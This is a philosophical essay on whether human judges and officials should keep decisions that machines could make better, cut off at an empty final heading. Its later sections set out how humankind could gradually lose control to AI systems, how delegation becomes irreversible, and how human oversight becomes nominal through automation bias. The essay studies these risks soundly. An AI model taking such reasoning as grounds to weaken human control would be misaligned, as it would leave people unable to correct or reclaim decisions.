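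Suits thinks games can be worthwhile in themselves, and that people play them partly to develop abilities that ordinary life has no use for. So calling this a game doesn't imply that it is trivial, and a judge's skill in weighing up a life and a crime might be worth preserving for the same reason. But the offender hasn't agreed to play. Suits jokes about a game he played against an official at his university, whose anger showed only as a bead of sweat rolling down his nose. Suits tried to produce three beads in fifteen minutes without threats or insults. The official took part without knowing it, but the game did no more than make him angry, whereas an offender could lose a year of his life.

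Another of Suits's examples is closer to sentencing. Mario Stewart, a racing driver, sees a child crawl onto the track. He can avoid the child only by leaving the track, which would disqualify him, so he runs over the child and finishes the race. Suits holds that Mario was still playing a game, because he broke none of the rules of racing, though many people would disagree. Mario did something terrible in order to go on playing, and the rule against leaving the track does not excuse him.

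The organisers of the race could add an exception for emergencies and hardly change the sport, because emergencies such as a child crawling onto the track are rare. In court, every sentence could harm someone. If the court let the machine take over whenever the judge's sentence would be worse for the offender or the public, she would decide only the cases in which it made no difference whether she or the machine chose the sentence. Her work would then do no harm, but it would also lose the seriousness that was supposed to make it meaningful.

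### Real needs and artificial purposes

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world, in which technology has advanced so far that no practical purpose requires human effort. People there could still have purposes, which he divides into natural and artificial ones. A natural purpose comes from something a person already needs or cares about, while an artificial purpose is one a person adopts to have something to do. According to The Independent, Bostrom's examples include climbing Everest, which nobody needs to do but in which people still find meaning. He also mentions caring for someone you love and making a gift by hand. A machine might make a better scarf, but a man who wants one that his sister knitted can't get it from a machine.

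The purpose created by requiring a human in the loop is artificial, though it looks natural at first. Offenders do need a judge, and they wait in jail if she stays at home, but only because the legislature has forbidden the machine that could replace her. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* considers a similar scheme, in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber then makes a real difference to somebody, but the reviewer finds such solutions a little gimmicky. The sadness and the relief would both be real, but the obvious way to end the sadness is to drop the pledge.

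A town could install sprinklers that put out nearly every fire, and its council could then turn them off so that the firefighters still have work. A firefighter who carried a child out of a burning house would have saved a life, and her purpose during the rescue would be real. But she would be appalled to learn that the council had left the child in danger to give her work, and she would want the sprinklers back on. The judge is in a similar position. Offenders really depend on her, but the legislature created that dependence so that she would have work.

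Whether her purpose is artificial therefore depends on why the law exists. If many offenders want a person to consider their cases, a law that gives them one meets a wish they already had. Her attention is then more like the sister's scarf, because they want it from a human being. She may find a good deal of meaning in giving it, even though the law was passed for the offenders' sake. Such a law could add more meaning to judges' lives than one passed for their own benefit.

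### Justifying a rule and justifying a sentence

A defender of the meaning argument can reply that the reason for a rule need not be the reason for what people do under it. John Rawls drew this distinction in 1955, using punishment as one example. A legislator may defend punishment because it reduces crime, while a judge sends a particular man to prison because he broke the law. Similarly, a legislature could keep human judges for the sake of meaning while each judge passes sentence for the sake of the offender, the victims and the public. The judge would then have the serious purpose that Elster thinks she needs.

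A person can evidently pursue a goal wholeheartedly while knowing that the activity exists for another reason. People may well found a chess club so that its members can enjoy themselves, and the members know this but still try to win. Elster says that a player who claims to play for elegance and not to win is deceiving himself, because there is no elegant way to lose. Suits points out that a long-distance runner can give three true answers when someone asks why he entered a race: to take part, to win, and to cross the line ahead of the others.

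But a judge's position differs from a chess player's. A computer plays better chess than any member of the club, but it can't win a member's game for him, because the victory wouldn't be his. An offender's interest in a just sentence can be met whether a judge or a machine decides it, and under the better-machine assumption the machine serves that interest better. A judge who acts for the offender's sake therefore has a reason to want the rule repealed. If she is glad of the rule, she cares about something besides his interests.

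Someone could still do their best under a rule that keeps people in charge. A doctor in a remote clinic without a scanner examines her patients by hand, and may find this the most meaningful work of her life. But if the clinic had a scanner and kept it locked so that she would feel needed, she would ask to use it.

Real judges may be less consistent than this. A judge listening to a victim probably isn't thinking about why the legislature kept her, and she might go for months without remembering it. She might also start by acting as if she were needed and come to feel needed again. Elster mentions Pascal's view that people end up with the preferences they began by faking, but warns that people who change their preferences only to fit what they say haven't formed them independently. A judge who convinces herself that offenders need her, because it would be painful to believe otherwise, has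 regained her sense of purpose by wishful thinking.

### When everyone knows the reason

Legislators have to debate a law before they pass it, so judges would normally know why they still had their jobs. The legislature could hide its reason by claiming to care about accountability. Elster accepts that the people who write a constitution may secretly hope for by-products that they can't coherently mention in public. But in *The Possibility of Rational Politics* he also says that a democratic society must reject any policy that it can't coherently explain to the person concerned. His example is telling a man that he is entitled to welfare because he isn't responsible for his own preferences. This explanation is incoherent because it treats him both as someone who can follow an argument and as someone driven by psychological forces.

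The legislature would have a similar problem with the judge. It would have to tell her to take each case seriously because a great deal depends on her, and then add that it had made the cases depend on her so that she would have something to take seriously. The more clearly she understood why the cases depended on her, the less that dependence would move her to take them seriously. This problem doesn't arise in Rawls's example, because a judge who learns that punishment exists to reduce crime has no reason to think that she is unnecessary.

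In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagined a society that deals with the problem by forgetting that its work is unnecessary. Machines meet every need, and people who want to feel useful build houses and solve scientific problems that computers have already solved. But they can't bear to think of their lives as mere games. So they persuade themselves that houses built by people are more valuable, convince others that computers are enemies of humanity, and pass laws against using them. Eventually everybody believes that the work is necessary.

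A requirement to keep judges in the loop might succeed in the same way if later generations of judges came to believe that offenders needed them. On Taylor's early theory, a contented Sisyphus lacks nothing, and neither would these judges. But if meaning requires contact with reality, as Nozick's experience machine suggests, a false belief that the legislature had created or allowed to spread is a poor basis for it. Offenders would also keep serving needless years because of a mistake that nobody had an interest in correcting.

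A judge can therefore act for the offender's sake under a rule made for the judge's own benefit, since the reason for a rule can differ from the reason for an act under it. But it doesn't follow that she can keep doing so contentedly once she knows the rule has no other justification.

### Benefits that legislators foresee

Legislators might say that they foresee the meaning but don't aim at it. A hospital can predict that some of the nurses it hires will become friends, but that isn't why it hires them. In the same way, a legislature could keep judges so that someone answers for each sentence, and expect many of them to find the work meaningful. Elster's objection doesn't apply to this law, because the law gives the judges a serious job.

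Meaning is merely a foreseen benefit if the legislators would pass the law even without that benefit. Suppose the extra errors of human judges do ten units of harm, and the meaning judges find in their work is worth three.

| Value of accountability | Without the meaning | With the meaning | What the meaning does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 > 10, so keep the judges | 15 > 10, so keep them | It is a bonus |
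| 8 | 8 < 10, so use the machine | 11 > 10, so keep them | It decides the matter |
| 0 | 0 < 10, so use the machine | 3 < 10, so use the machine | It is not enough |

When accountability is worth twelve units, the legislators can truthfully say they weren't aiming at meaning, but then they don't need the meaning argument. When it is worth eight, the law depends on the meaning, whatever they say about their intentions. This second case is the most favourable to the meaning argument. A judge who learns the whole reason for the law still knows that it matters a great deal that she answers for each sentence, so she can take the work seriously, and the three units of meaning are likely to materialise. Meaning can therefore decide the matter when the other reasons on each side are nearly equal.

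If accountability is worth nothing, the result depends on the size of the errors. If human judges do only two units of extra harm, the three units of meaning still favour keeping them. But the machine would do every part of a judge's work in that court better, and if she knows this, the three units may shrink until they no longer outweigh the two. A legislature that keeps judges for the sake of meaning therefore has to count only the meaning that would remain after it explained why it kept them.

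### Jury service

Juries are the best evidence that an institution can have several purposes at once, including the good of the people who serve in it. Tocqueville called the American jury a free school. *Democracy's "Free School"* explains that he thought jurors learn about the law, work alongside legal professionals, and come away with more respect for political institutions and more interest in their own part in them. Some present-day defenders of the jury regret its decline for this reason. Tocqueville even wrote that he didn't know whether juries were useful to the parties in a case, but was sure they were very good for the people who decided it.

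A judge who repeated that remark to the jury at the start of a murder trial would help no one. Still, many jurors have heard that jury service makes better citizens, and knowing it doesn't seem to spoil the experience, probably because they can also see a man in the dock who needs a verdict. A mock trial could teach them the same law, but they would know that nobody was going to prison, so they would probably argue less carefully and remember less.

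The purposes of jury service don't have to be equally important, but at least one besides helping jurors learn has to be enough to make the jurors necessary. At present, jurors are needed to reach a sound verdict. If a machine found the facts more accurately than any jury, there would have to be another reason to have jurors. It might be that the accused should face people who could one day be on trial themselves, or that ordinary citizens should be able to refuse to convict someone under an unjust law. Either purpose would give jurors good reason to take the trial seriously, and they could go on learning from it.

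Professional judges can serve other purposes too, such as answering for the sentence or giving the offender a hearing. But if a machine and its operators did all of this, a judge kept on only for the good of her own life would be like a juror at a trial that served only to educate him. The accused would be put through the trial for the juror's benefit, and the juror would probably learn less from it once he realised this.

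## Humankind's control over its own future

The meaning argument may be stronger as a claim about humankind than as a claim about judges. On this version, people should direct their own history, even if machines would do some things better. If a court keeps a human judge because the work makes her life more meaningful, her mistakes harm offenders. But if a whole people governs itself less well than a machine would, those who suffer from the mistakes are largely those who made them.

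The argument that humankind should control its own future gives humankind a purpose, not meaning to any one person's life, so a defender has to explain why it matters that humans direct history at all.

### Progress as people's own work

The boldest explanation comes from Immanuel Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, an essay of 1784. Its third thesis is that people should produce by their own reason everything that goes beyond bare animal existence, and should enjoy no happiness or perfection except what they have made in this way. The argument runs roughly as follows:

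1. Nature does nothing in vain.
2. Nature gave people reason and free will to live by in place of instinct, and hands in place of horns, claws or fangs.
3. So nature meant food, safety, pleasure, knowledge and even goodness of heart to be people's own work.
4. If people rise from barbarism to happiness, they alone deserve the credit.
5. Nature therefore seems to have cared more about people's rational self-esteem than about their well-being.

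If this is right, a machine that made everyone better off could still keep humankind from fulfilling its purpose. But human reason built the machine, and Kant doesn't require each generation to earn what it has. He finds it strange but unavoidable that earlier generations work on a building that only the last will live in. People who live comfortably under machines their grandparents designed would be much like that last generation. A Kantian can reply that the last generation was supposed to have fully developed its reason, which people who left their thinking to machines would not have done. Kant's view counts against machines that let human reason decay, but not against every machine that governs well.

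In his sixth thesis, Kant argues that people need a master to make them obey laws that hold for everyone, because each is tempted to exempt himself. But the master must also be human, so he needs a master too, and Kant concludes that there is no complete solution. A machine without selfish impulses might provide one. Kant also says that humankind must achieve a just constitution itself, so he could more easily accept a constitution that people wrote and machines enforced than one that machines wrote.

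Few people now share Kant's first premise, since biologists explain hands by natural selection, which has no plan. Guyer (2012) points out in *Nature, Freedom, and Happiness* that Kant's own aim is hard to interpret because the opening pages don't clearly state why he puts these theses forward. Someone could still hold, as an ideal, that happiness is better when people have earned it, but would need a new argument for it. The ideal also adds little meaning to individual lives. Kant thought that individuals and peoples further nature's goal without knowing it, and would care little about it if they knew. On Wolf's theory, a judge who served such a goal without knowing it would get no meaning from it.

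### Religious and industry views of human purpose

A purpose given by God doesn't depend on Kant's view of nature. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a document on artificial and human intelligence, describes science and technical skill as part of humanity's collaboration with God in perfecting creation. It holds that only humans are moral agents, who decide freely and accept the consequences. It concludes that human decision-makers should bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI and should not rely on it too much.

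This argument requires only that someone answer for decisions, and a hospital director who adopts a diagnostic machine and answers for its results could meet that requirement. The document says that people who follow a machine's results are responsible for the power they have delegated. It also holds that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements, so people would not lose worth by handing over their decisions. It teaches that all human capacities, including autonomy, come from God for the service of others. A clinician who harmed her patients by keeping a decision for her own fulfilment would be misusing that gift.

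Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on capital and labour, a date that links AI to the Church's older teaching about industrial work.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a secular argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a task doesn't become meaningless because an AI could do it better. His reason was that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He thought meaning comes mostly from human relationships, not economic labour. He has a commercial interest in AI, but his argument is fair when applied to friendship, gardening or playing Go. It doesn't settle whether people should govern themselves, because they could have close friends and absorbing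 hobbies in a world whose direction they had no say in.

### The good despot

John Stuart Mill defended self-government without appealing to a plan of nature or of God. Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, attacks the old saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if only the despot were sure to be good. As with his automatons, he grants his opponents almost everything at the start:

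1. Suppose that an absolute ruler gives a country good laws, fair courts, light taxes and able officials.
2. The people then have no voice in their common affairs.
3. Hardly anyone takes the trouble to think about a question when the thinking can have no effect.
4. So most people lose their understanding of public affairs, apart from a few scholars and officials.
5. People who have nothing to do for their country also stop caring about it.
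6. A people in this condition declines, and may fall to a worse ruler at home or a stronger one abroad.

Mill argues that in a civilised country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because people under a bad one would still have the spirit to rebel. His example is Rome, where he says the mild despotism of Augustus prepared people for Tiberius.

The steps after step 2 are claims about how people behave, and Mill offers little evidence for them. Besides the example of Rome, he relies on a sweeping and prejudiced belief that "Oriental" peoples stagnate. Step 3 may also be too broad, since a single voter in a large democracy has almost no effect on policy either, yet many voters follow politics closely. Perhaps they do so because voters together can change the government. If so, collective power keeps people thinking, and a people could have that power without taking part in daily administration.

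Mill calls the improvement of the people the principal element of good government, so by his standard a despot who neglected it would not be governing well. But he argues that any real education would make the despot's subjects want to control their own actions. If Mill is right, a machine that governed people and counted their development among its goals would eventually lead them to ask to govern in its place.

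### A machine that people can switch off

If a machine governed the country well and citizens could switch it off, some of Mill's objections to rule by a good king would no longer apply. He doubted that a king could attend to every district in a twenty-four-hour day, but software can handle thousands of cases at once. A machine also doesn't die and leave power to a bad successor such as Tiberius, although somebody could alter it or replace it with a worse one.

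The off switch matters more because it lets people remove the machine. Mill imagined a despot who allowed a free press, local government and elected councils. Even then, he said, citizens would hold their liberty "on sufferance", because the despot could withdraw it at any moment. Mill thought a monarch who gave way to public opinion was a constitutional king rather than a despot, distinguished only by the fact that nobody could remove him. A machine that people could switch off would itself govern on sufferance, so they wouldn't be its subjects in the sense that troubled Mill.

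Mill's worry about passivity still partly applies, because it depends on what people do and not on their legal rights. If nobody touches the switch for sixty years, most citizens will have had as little to do for their country as the subjects of Augustus. But if they vote every five years on whether to renew the machine's mandate and what it should aim at, they have a practical question to think about, and voters today seldom do much more. Mill's argument is therefore strong against a machine that governs without consulting the public, but weak against one that people regularly instruct and could dismiss.

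Mill accepted temporary dictatorship in extreme emergencies, if a free people chose it and strictly limited its length, and if the dictator used his power to remove obstacles to freedom. Giving a machine a limited mandate would be similar, though better administration is a less pressing reason for it than an emergency.

### How reasonable delegations can add up

The people under Mill's despot know that he rules them, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone deciding that they should. The paper starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly provide what people want. This is partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But people also influence these systems without intending to, because the systems can't run without human work. A government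 needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse an order, so it has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.

If machines do most of the work, this second influence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a "rentier state", which lives on oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. Sharing out the profits would keep people fed, but they would depend for their income on a government that no longer relied on them. Companies that gained from automation could also use their wealth to push laws and public opinion towards more of it.

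Each step can still be reasonable for whoever takes it. Suppose a country has 100 public offices that each serve the same number of people. Automating one office is worth 3 units to the people it serves. It also makes the government slightly less dependent on its citizens, which does 5 units of harm. That harm is spread evenly across the country, so the people served by each office bear 0.05 units of it.

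| What the offices do | Gain to each group | Loss to each group | Result for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this office automates | 3 | 0.05 | 2.95 better off |
| All 100 automate | 3 | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 2 worse off |

Every office has a good reason to automate, whatever the others do, but if all of them do, everyone ends up worse off than if none had. Only a rule that covers every office can prevent this, even if each one uses good judgment. This gives supporters of requiring a human in the loop a better argument than they have when the requirement would apply to a single court.

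Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states that insist on close human oversight to fall behind competitors that don't. They list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among the possible remedies, but think such rules would mostly be stopgaps. The more a rule disadvantages those who follow it, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and the only country to keep a rule could lose influence to countries that dropped it. Kant similarly argued that no state could perfect its constitution until states had lawful relations with one another.

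The account describes a mechanism but doesn't measure its strength. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with oil states gives the account some support, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a government doesn't depend on taxpayers.

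### Danger and loss of meaning

Kulveit and colleagues fear that economies and states will stop providing what people want, and in the worst case will let people go without food or energy. This is a claim about safety. In a footnote, they set aside whether these systems are ethical or just. They don't argue that directing civilisation is humankind's purpose, or that lives would have less meaning without it.

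They come closest to such a claim when they distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have less and less influence. They call relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's standard of living falls, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends of their own choosing. This reason would no longer apply if machines kept directing resources towards exactly those ends.

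So testing the claim about meaning requires a case in which losing control is safe. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them, but industrial farms also treat cattle badly and kill them. A better comparison is a much-loved dog whose owner knows what it enjoys and provides it. Many people would be dismayed to learn that humankind would live like this forever, which is some evidence that they value control for more than safety. But they may still be reacting to danger, because anyone who imagines depending entirely on an owner's goodwill also imagines that the owner could change his mind.

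People may also differ about this more than philosophers expect. In another footnote, Kulveit and colleagues note that many past cultures would have found it wrong or incomprehensible to treat individual freedom as a central source of meaning. A monk who has vowed obedience may think that a good life consists in serving well rather than in being in charge. Such disagreement doesn't refute the claim that humankind should govern itself, but defenders of that claim can't say that everyone already believes it.

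### Whether people could still judge the goals

Machines could make every individual decision while people chose the goals and kept the power to take decisions back. This arrangement seems to give people both good decisions and control. Judges would no longer pass sentence and doctors would no longer choose treatments, but citizens would decide what punishment and medicine are for.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, imagines an AI that flawlessly carries out any task people specify but has no authority to decide which purposes should govern. A city could ask it to improve a district's streets, but somebody would first have to decide whether faster traffic matters more than safe pedestrians, clean air or cheap housing, because accuracy in carrying out the task can't settle that.

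Yao treats choosing goals as a skill that people learn. They learn to tell a passing desire from a considered commitment, and to notice when a measure has replaced the purpose it was meant to serve. If machines keep presenting goals already ranked and ready to carry out, people may get too little practice to notice that they could have asked for something else. Yao calls the general danger "capacity dissolution", in which good results keep arriving but people lose the ability to explain, challenge or revise what produces them. As with Kulveit and colleagues' delegations, each step may be sensible. For example, a teacher with too many pupils lets a model draft her comments, or an overwhelmed public office automates its triage. But each success can remove another chance to learn to supervise the machine.

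This is a conceptual argument, and Yao doesn't claim to have measured any such loss. One can doubt how far it extends, because people can judge a task's purpose without performing the task. Someone who has never built a bridge can still say where the town needs one. But they do need to know what the chosen goal leads to. A rule that gives ventilators to the patients with the most years left to live may sound right until citizens see how often it excludes disabled people. So those who set goals have to keep looking at individual cases, though they don't have to decide them.

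Yao compares the arrangement with representative democracy, in which citizens leave lawmaking to others but can still understand, criticise and replace them. Not everyone has to master everything, as long as the ability to ask for reasons and change the rules is spread widely enough. Yao says the argument does not defend human involvement for its own sake. It supports schools, public hearings and practice on hard cases, but gives no general reason to forbid machines from making decisions.

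### Delegation that people can reverse

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat disempowerment as permanent only if humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. They argue that delegation alone doesn't have this result, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By that standard, a legal power to take decisions back doesn't make an arrangement reversible if nobody can realistically use it.

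| Arrangement | Who chooses the goals | Can people lawfully end it? | Could they manage afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine has a five-year mandate, and officials keep their skills in practice | Citizens | Yes | Yes, though less well |
| The machine has an off switch, but nobody else can do the work | Citizens | Yes | Not for many years |
| The machine proposes the goals, and citizens always approve them | Citizens in name | Yes | Perhaps, but they may see no reason to try |
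| The people grant the machine power for ever | The generation that made the grant | No | It makes no difference |

To keep a delegation reversible, a country has to train people for work that machines do better, and may have to let them do some of it for real. This is a reason for limited human involvement even on the assumption that machines decide better, but only as a safeguard, and only as much as the risk justifies. For example, keeping enough trained people to run the courts again if necessary doesn't require a human judge at every sentencing.

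### Giving up control for good

A people might still prefer the last arrangement, perhaps because it was tired of bad governments and wanted to make sure that no demagogue could ever switch the machine off. If everyone agreed, it is not obvious who could complain. In *On Liberty*, Mill denied that anyone may sell himself into slavery, because we respect a man's choices for the sake of his freedom, and by this choice he gives up all his later ones. The same reasoning applies to a people that would give up all its later decisions by handing them permanently to a machine.

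A stronger objection is that a people includes future generations as well as those alive when it votes. A generation that hands over power permanently mostly binds others, unlike a man who sells himself. Every generation binds later ones to some extent, by building dams, running up debts or writing constitutions. But later generations can usually repay a debt or amend a constitution, while a permanent transfer of power would leave them no way to change anything.

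People might still want to change the arrangement even if the machine governs well. The better-machine assumption is only that the machine decides well by a standard people have chosen, and people change their standards. If the voters of 1850 had set up a flawless machine to apply their idea of a good society for ever, in most countries it would still be keeping women from voting. Present voters have no guarantee that their standards will look better in 2200. A machine could avoid this problem by revising its goals as people's views changed, but then people would still be choosing the goals, and they would have handed over less power than it first seemed.

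Later generations can't authorize anyone to speak for them now. A parliament could appoint a guardian for them, but the guardian would have to guess what they wanted, and so would a machine. The case for leaving the choice open doesn't depend on that guess, because later generations could still give up control but couldn't regain it if the present generation had given it up for good. Waiting leaves people to suffer from human mistakes in the meantime, though delegating decisions reversibly would prevent most of that harm. A generation can also give up control for good without voting to, by letting the last people who could do the work retire.

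### Minorities and foreigners

A self-governing people has a reply to the objection that its mistakes harm others. Mill's proviso that people may act on their own opinions at their own risk applies much better to such a people than to a judge, because citizens live under the laws they make. If a village of 300 unanimously decided to run its own school, even though a machine would run it slightly better, an outsider who complained on the villagers' behalf would be interfering. The children would still have a complaint, however.

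Real peoples are never unanimous, and their mistakes harm some groups more than others. In an invented country of a million people, a tenth belong to a minority. Human officials wrongly refuse welfare to 1,000 more people a year than a machine would, and 600 of these belong to the minority. Each refusal causes ninety days of hardship, or 2,160 hours.

- For the minority, the average loss is 600 ÷ 100,000 × 2,160, or about thirteen hours a year each.
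- For everyone else, it is 400 ÷ 900,000 × 2,160, or about one hour a year each.

If living in a country that people govern is worth five hours of hardship a year to each inhabitant, the majority has good reason to keep its officials, and so does the country as a whole if it simply adds up gains and losses. The minority has good reason to object, because its members share in self-government but bear thirteen times the hardship for it, and the majority can outvote them every time. Arneson's argument that nobody has a right to power over others which makes their lives worse applies to a majority as well as to a clinician. The majority could answer the objection by letting the machine decide welfare claims and keeping for itself the choices whose burdens fall more evenly, or by giving each claimant the right to choose who decides.

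Some of the people affected by a country's high-stakes decisions, such as children and foreign residents, have no vote. War is the clearest case, because the dead will include citizens of another country, who gain nothing from the first country's control over its own future. Humankind as a whole includes everyone, so in that respect the argument for keeping people in charge is strongest when it concerns humankind's control over its future. But no parliament represents humankind. In practice some governments and companies decide on its behalf, and most of the people who live with the results belong to none of them.

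## What human involvement preserves in practice

The last premise of the meaning argument is that legally requiring a person to approve a machine's decisions preserves meaning in her life. A legislature can't make her think about the decisions she approves, so whether the premise holds depends both on what the law requires her to do and on what she actually does once the machine has proposed an answer.

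### What existing rules demand

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions unless the person affected explicitly consents, a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. If the decision rests on consent or a contract, that person can still contest the result, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene.

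Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the software produced. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the details of the calculation secret, and said that its clients made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

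The judges considered what determines the outcome rather than who formally decides. They worried that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation. They said the article was meant to protect individuals from the risks of automated processing, including discrimination, and did not mention any interest the bank's staff might have in making the decision. A reviewer who merely signs would not satisfy the article's safeguards either. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, a set of data-protection guidelines, states that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision and must assess all the relevant data.

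The EU AI Act's current rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers "high-risk" systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a veto may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to police or border control where the law considers it disproportionate.

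For courts, Recital 61 in the Act's preamble goes further. It allows AI to support judges but not to replace them, because "final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". It treats such systems as high-risk because of their possible effects on the rule of law, individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial. Under Article 14, the aim of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU's earlier, non-binding ethics guidelines linked human oversight to human autonomy, but Article 14 does not. Autonomy is closer to meaning than safety is, though it is not the same thing.

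The oversight rules don't yet bind most of the systems they were written for. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The deadline for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products already covered by safety legislation, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

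### Firing by machine

California's governor signed a narrower rule, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer who relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, and must tell the employee so in writing. If the reviewer finds the output wrong, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The law takes effect in July 2027, with a penalty of $500 per violation.

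California's No Robo Bosses Act leaves a good deal of room for nominal review. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies". The reviewer may also corroborate the machine's output with the same data the machine used, so if those data are wrong, she may repeat the mistake. An earlier version of the bill required an independent investigation whenever a system helped with the decision, and employers objected that this would apply equally whether the software informed 1% of the decision or 99%.

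*SB 947* (2026), an analysis of that earlier version by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, illustrates the problem with the case of a Mr Diallo. His entry pass stopped working, then he lost access to his company's computer systems, and finally someone escorted him from the building. His previous manager, who had lost his own job, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. His current manager could do nothing, and the company took three weeks to work out why the system had fired Diallo.

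The case is a good argument for giving somebody the power to stop an automated dismissal. It has nothing to do with whether managers find meaning in firing people, which most would probably be glad to give up. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argued that unregulated systems expose workers to discrimination, lower pay, dangerous conditions and unjust dismissal. In Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the union leader Lorena Gonzalez appealed to "the dignity of work". She was talking about the employee who might lose the job, not the manager who decides, although the phrase sounds more like the meaning argument.

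McNerney also said that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans", a claim about people in general that resembles the argument that humankind should direct its own future. But a union can waive the statute in a collective agreement that protects workers in other ways. Such a waiver makes sense if the protection exists for the workers' sake, but not if it exists to keep a human activity going. The employers' associations, whose members would make the decisions, opposed the bill because of its costs.

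AB 1979, another California law of 2026, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. This law seems more protective of the person making the decision, but a doctor who exercises judgment satisfies it even if she finds her work tedious.

None of these rules is based on the purpose or meaning of the decider's life. Legislators may have overlooked a good reason, so this doesn't refute the meaning argument. It may even support the argument, since people find it easier to take work seriously when somebody else needs it. But nobody designed these rules to preserve meaning, and an organisation can comply with them while preserving very little of it.

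### Signing without deciding

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they struggle to judge whether an algorithm's output is right and, when they override it, often do so for bad reasons. As a result, he argued, the policies give a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems. He proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm, with evidence that their form of oversight works, and then submit the plan to public review.

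An overseer may also become what Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures she barely controlled. The examples in Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, the operators took much of the blame, although automation had limited what they could see and do. An overseer in this position is held responsible without having the power that might have made the responsibility worthwhile.

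Both works predate the language models that many professionals now consult. Newer experiments suggest that knowing about automation bias is not enough to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI, along with advice from a language model that they were free to ignore. Half received correct advice on every case, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The doctors given faulty advice scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the rest.

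The experiment was small, and the gap doesn't isolate the harm of bad advice, because the comparison group had the benefit of good advice instead of working alone. Half the cases also contained an error, far more than a good system would make. A doctor who meets an error once in fifty cases has less reason to look for one, so she might miss a larger share.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI systems. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their own biases still influenced their decisions, even with the fair system, which means they affected the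 results, though not in the way oversight was meant to.

Evidence from courts supports the same conclusion. Albright found that recommendations changed many marginal bail decisions, so judges often follow the software when they might have gone either way. But the judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study overrode their algorithm often enough for the researchers to show that most of them did it badly.

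Those overrides partly support the meaning argument, because a judge who overrules the machine has made the decision herself. But her decisions were usually worse than the machine's, and a critic of oversight would count the overrides as a failure. Deferring to the machine is also a failure of oversight, and unlike stubbornly overruling it, deference removes the judge's own contribution from the decision.

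### What the person adds to the result

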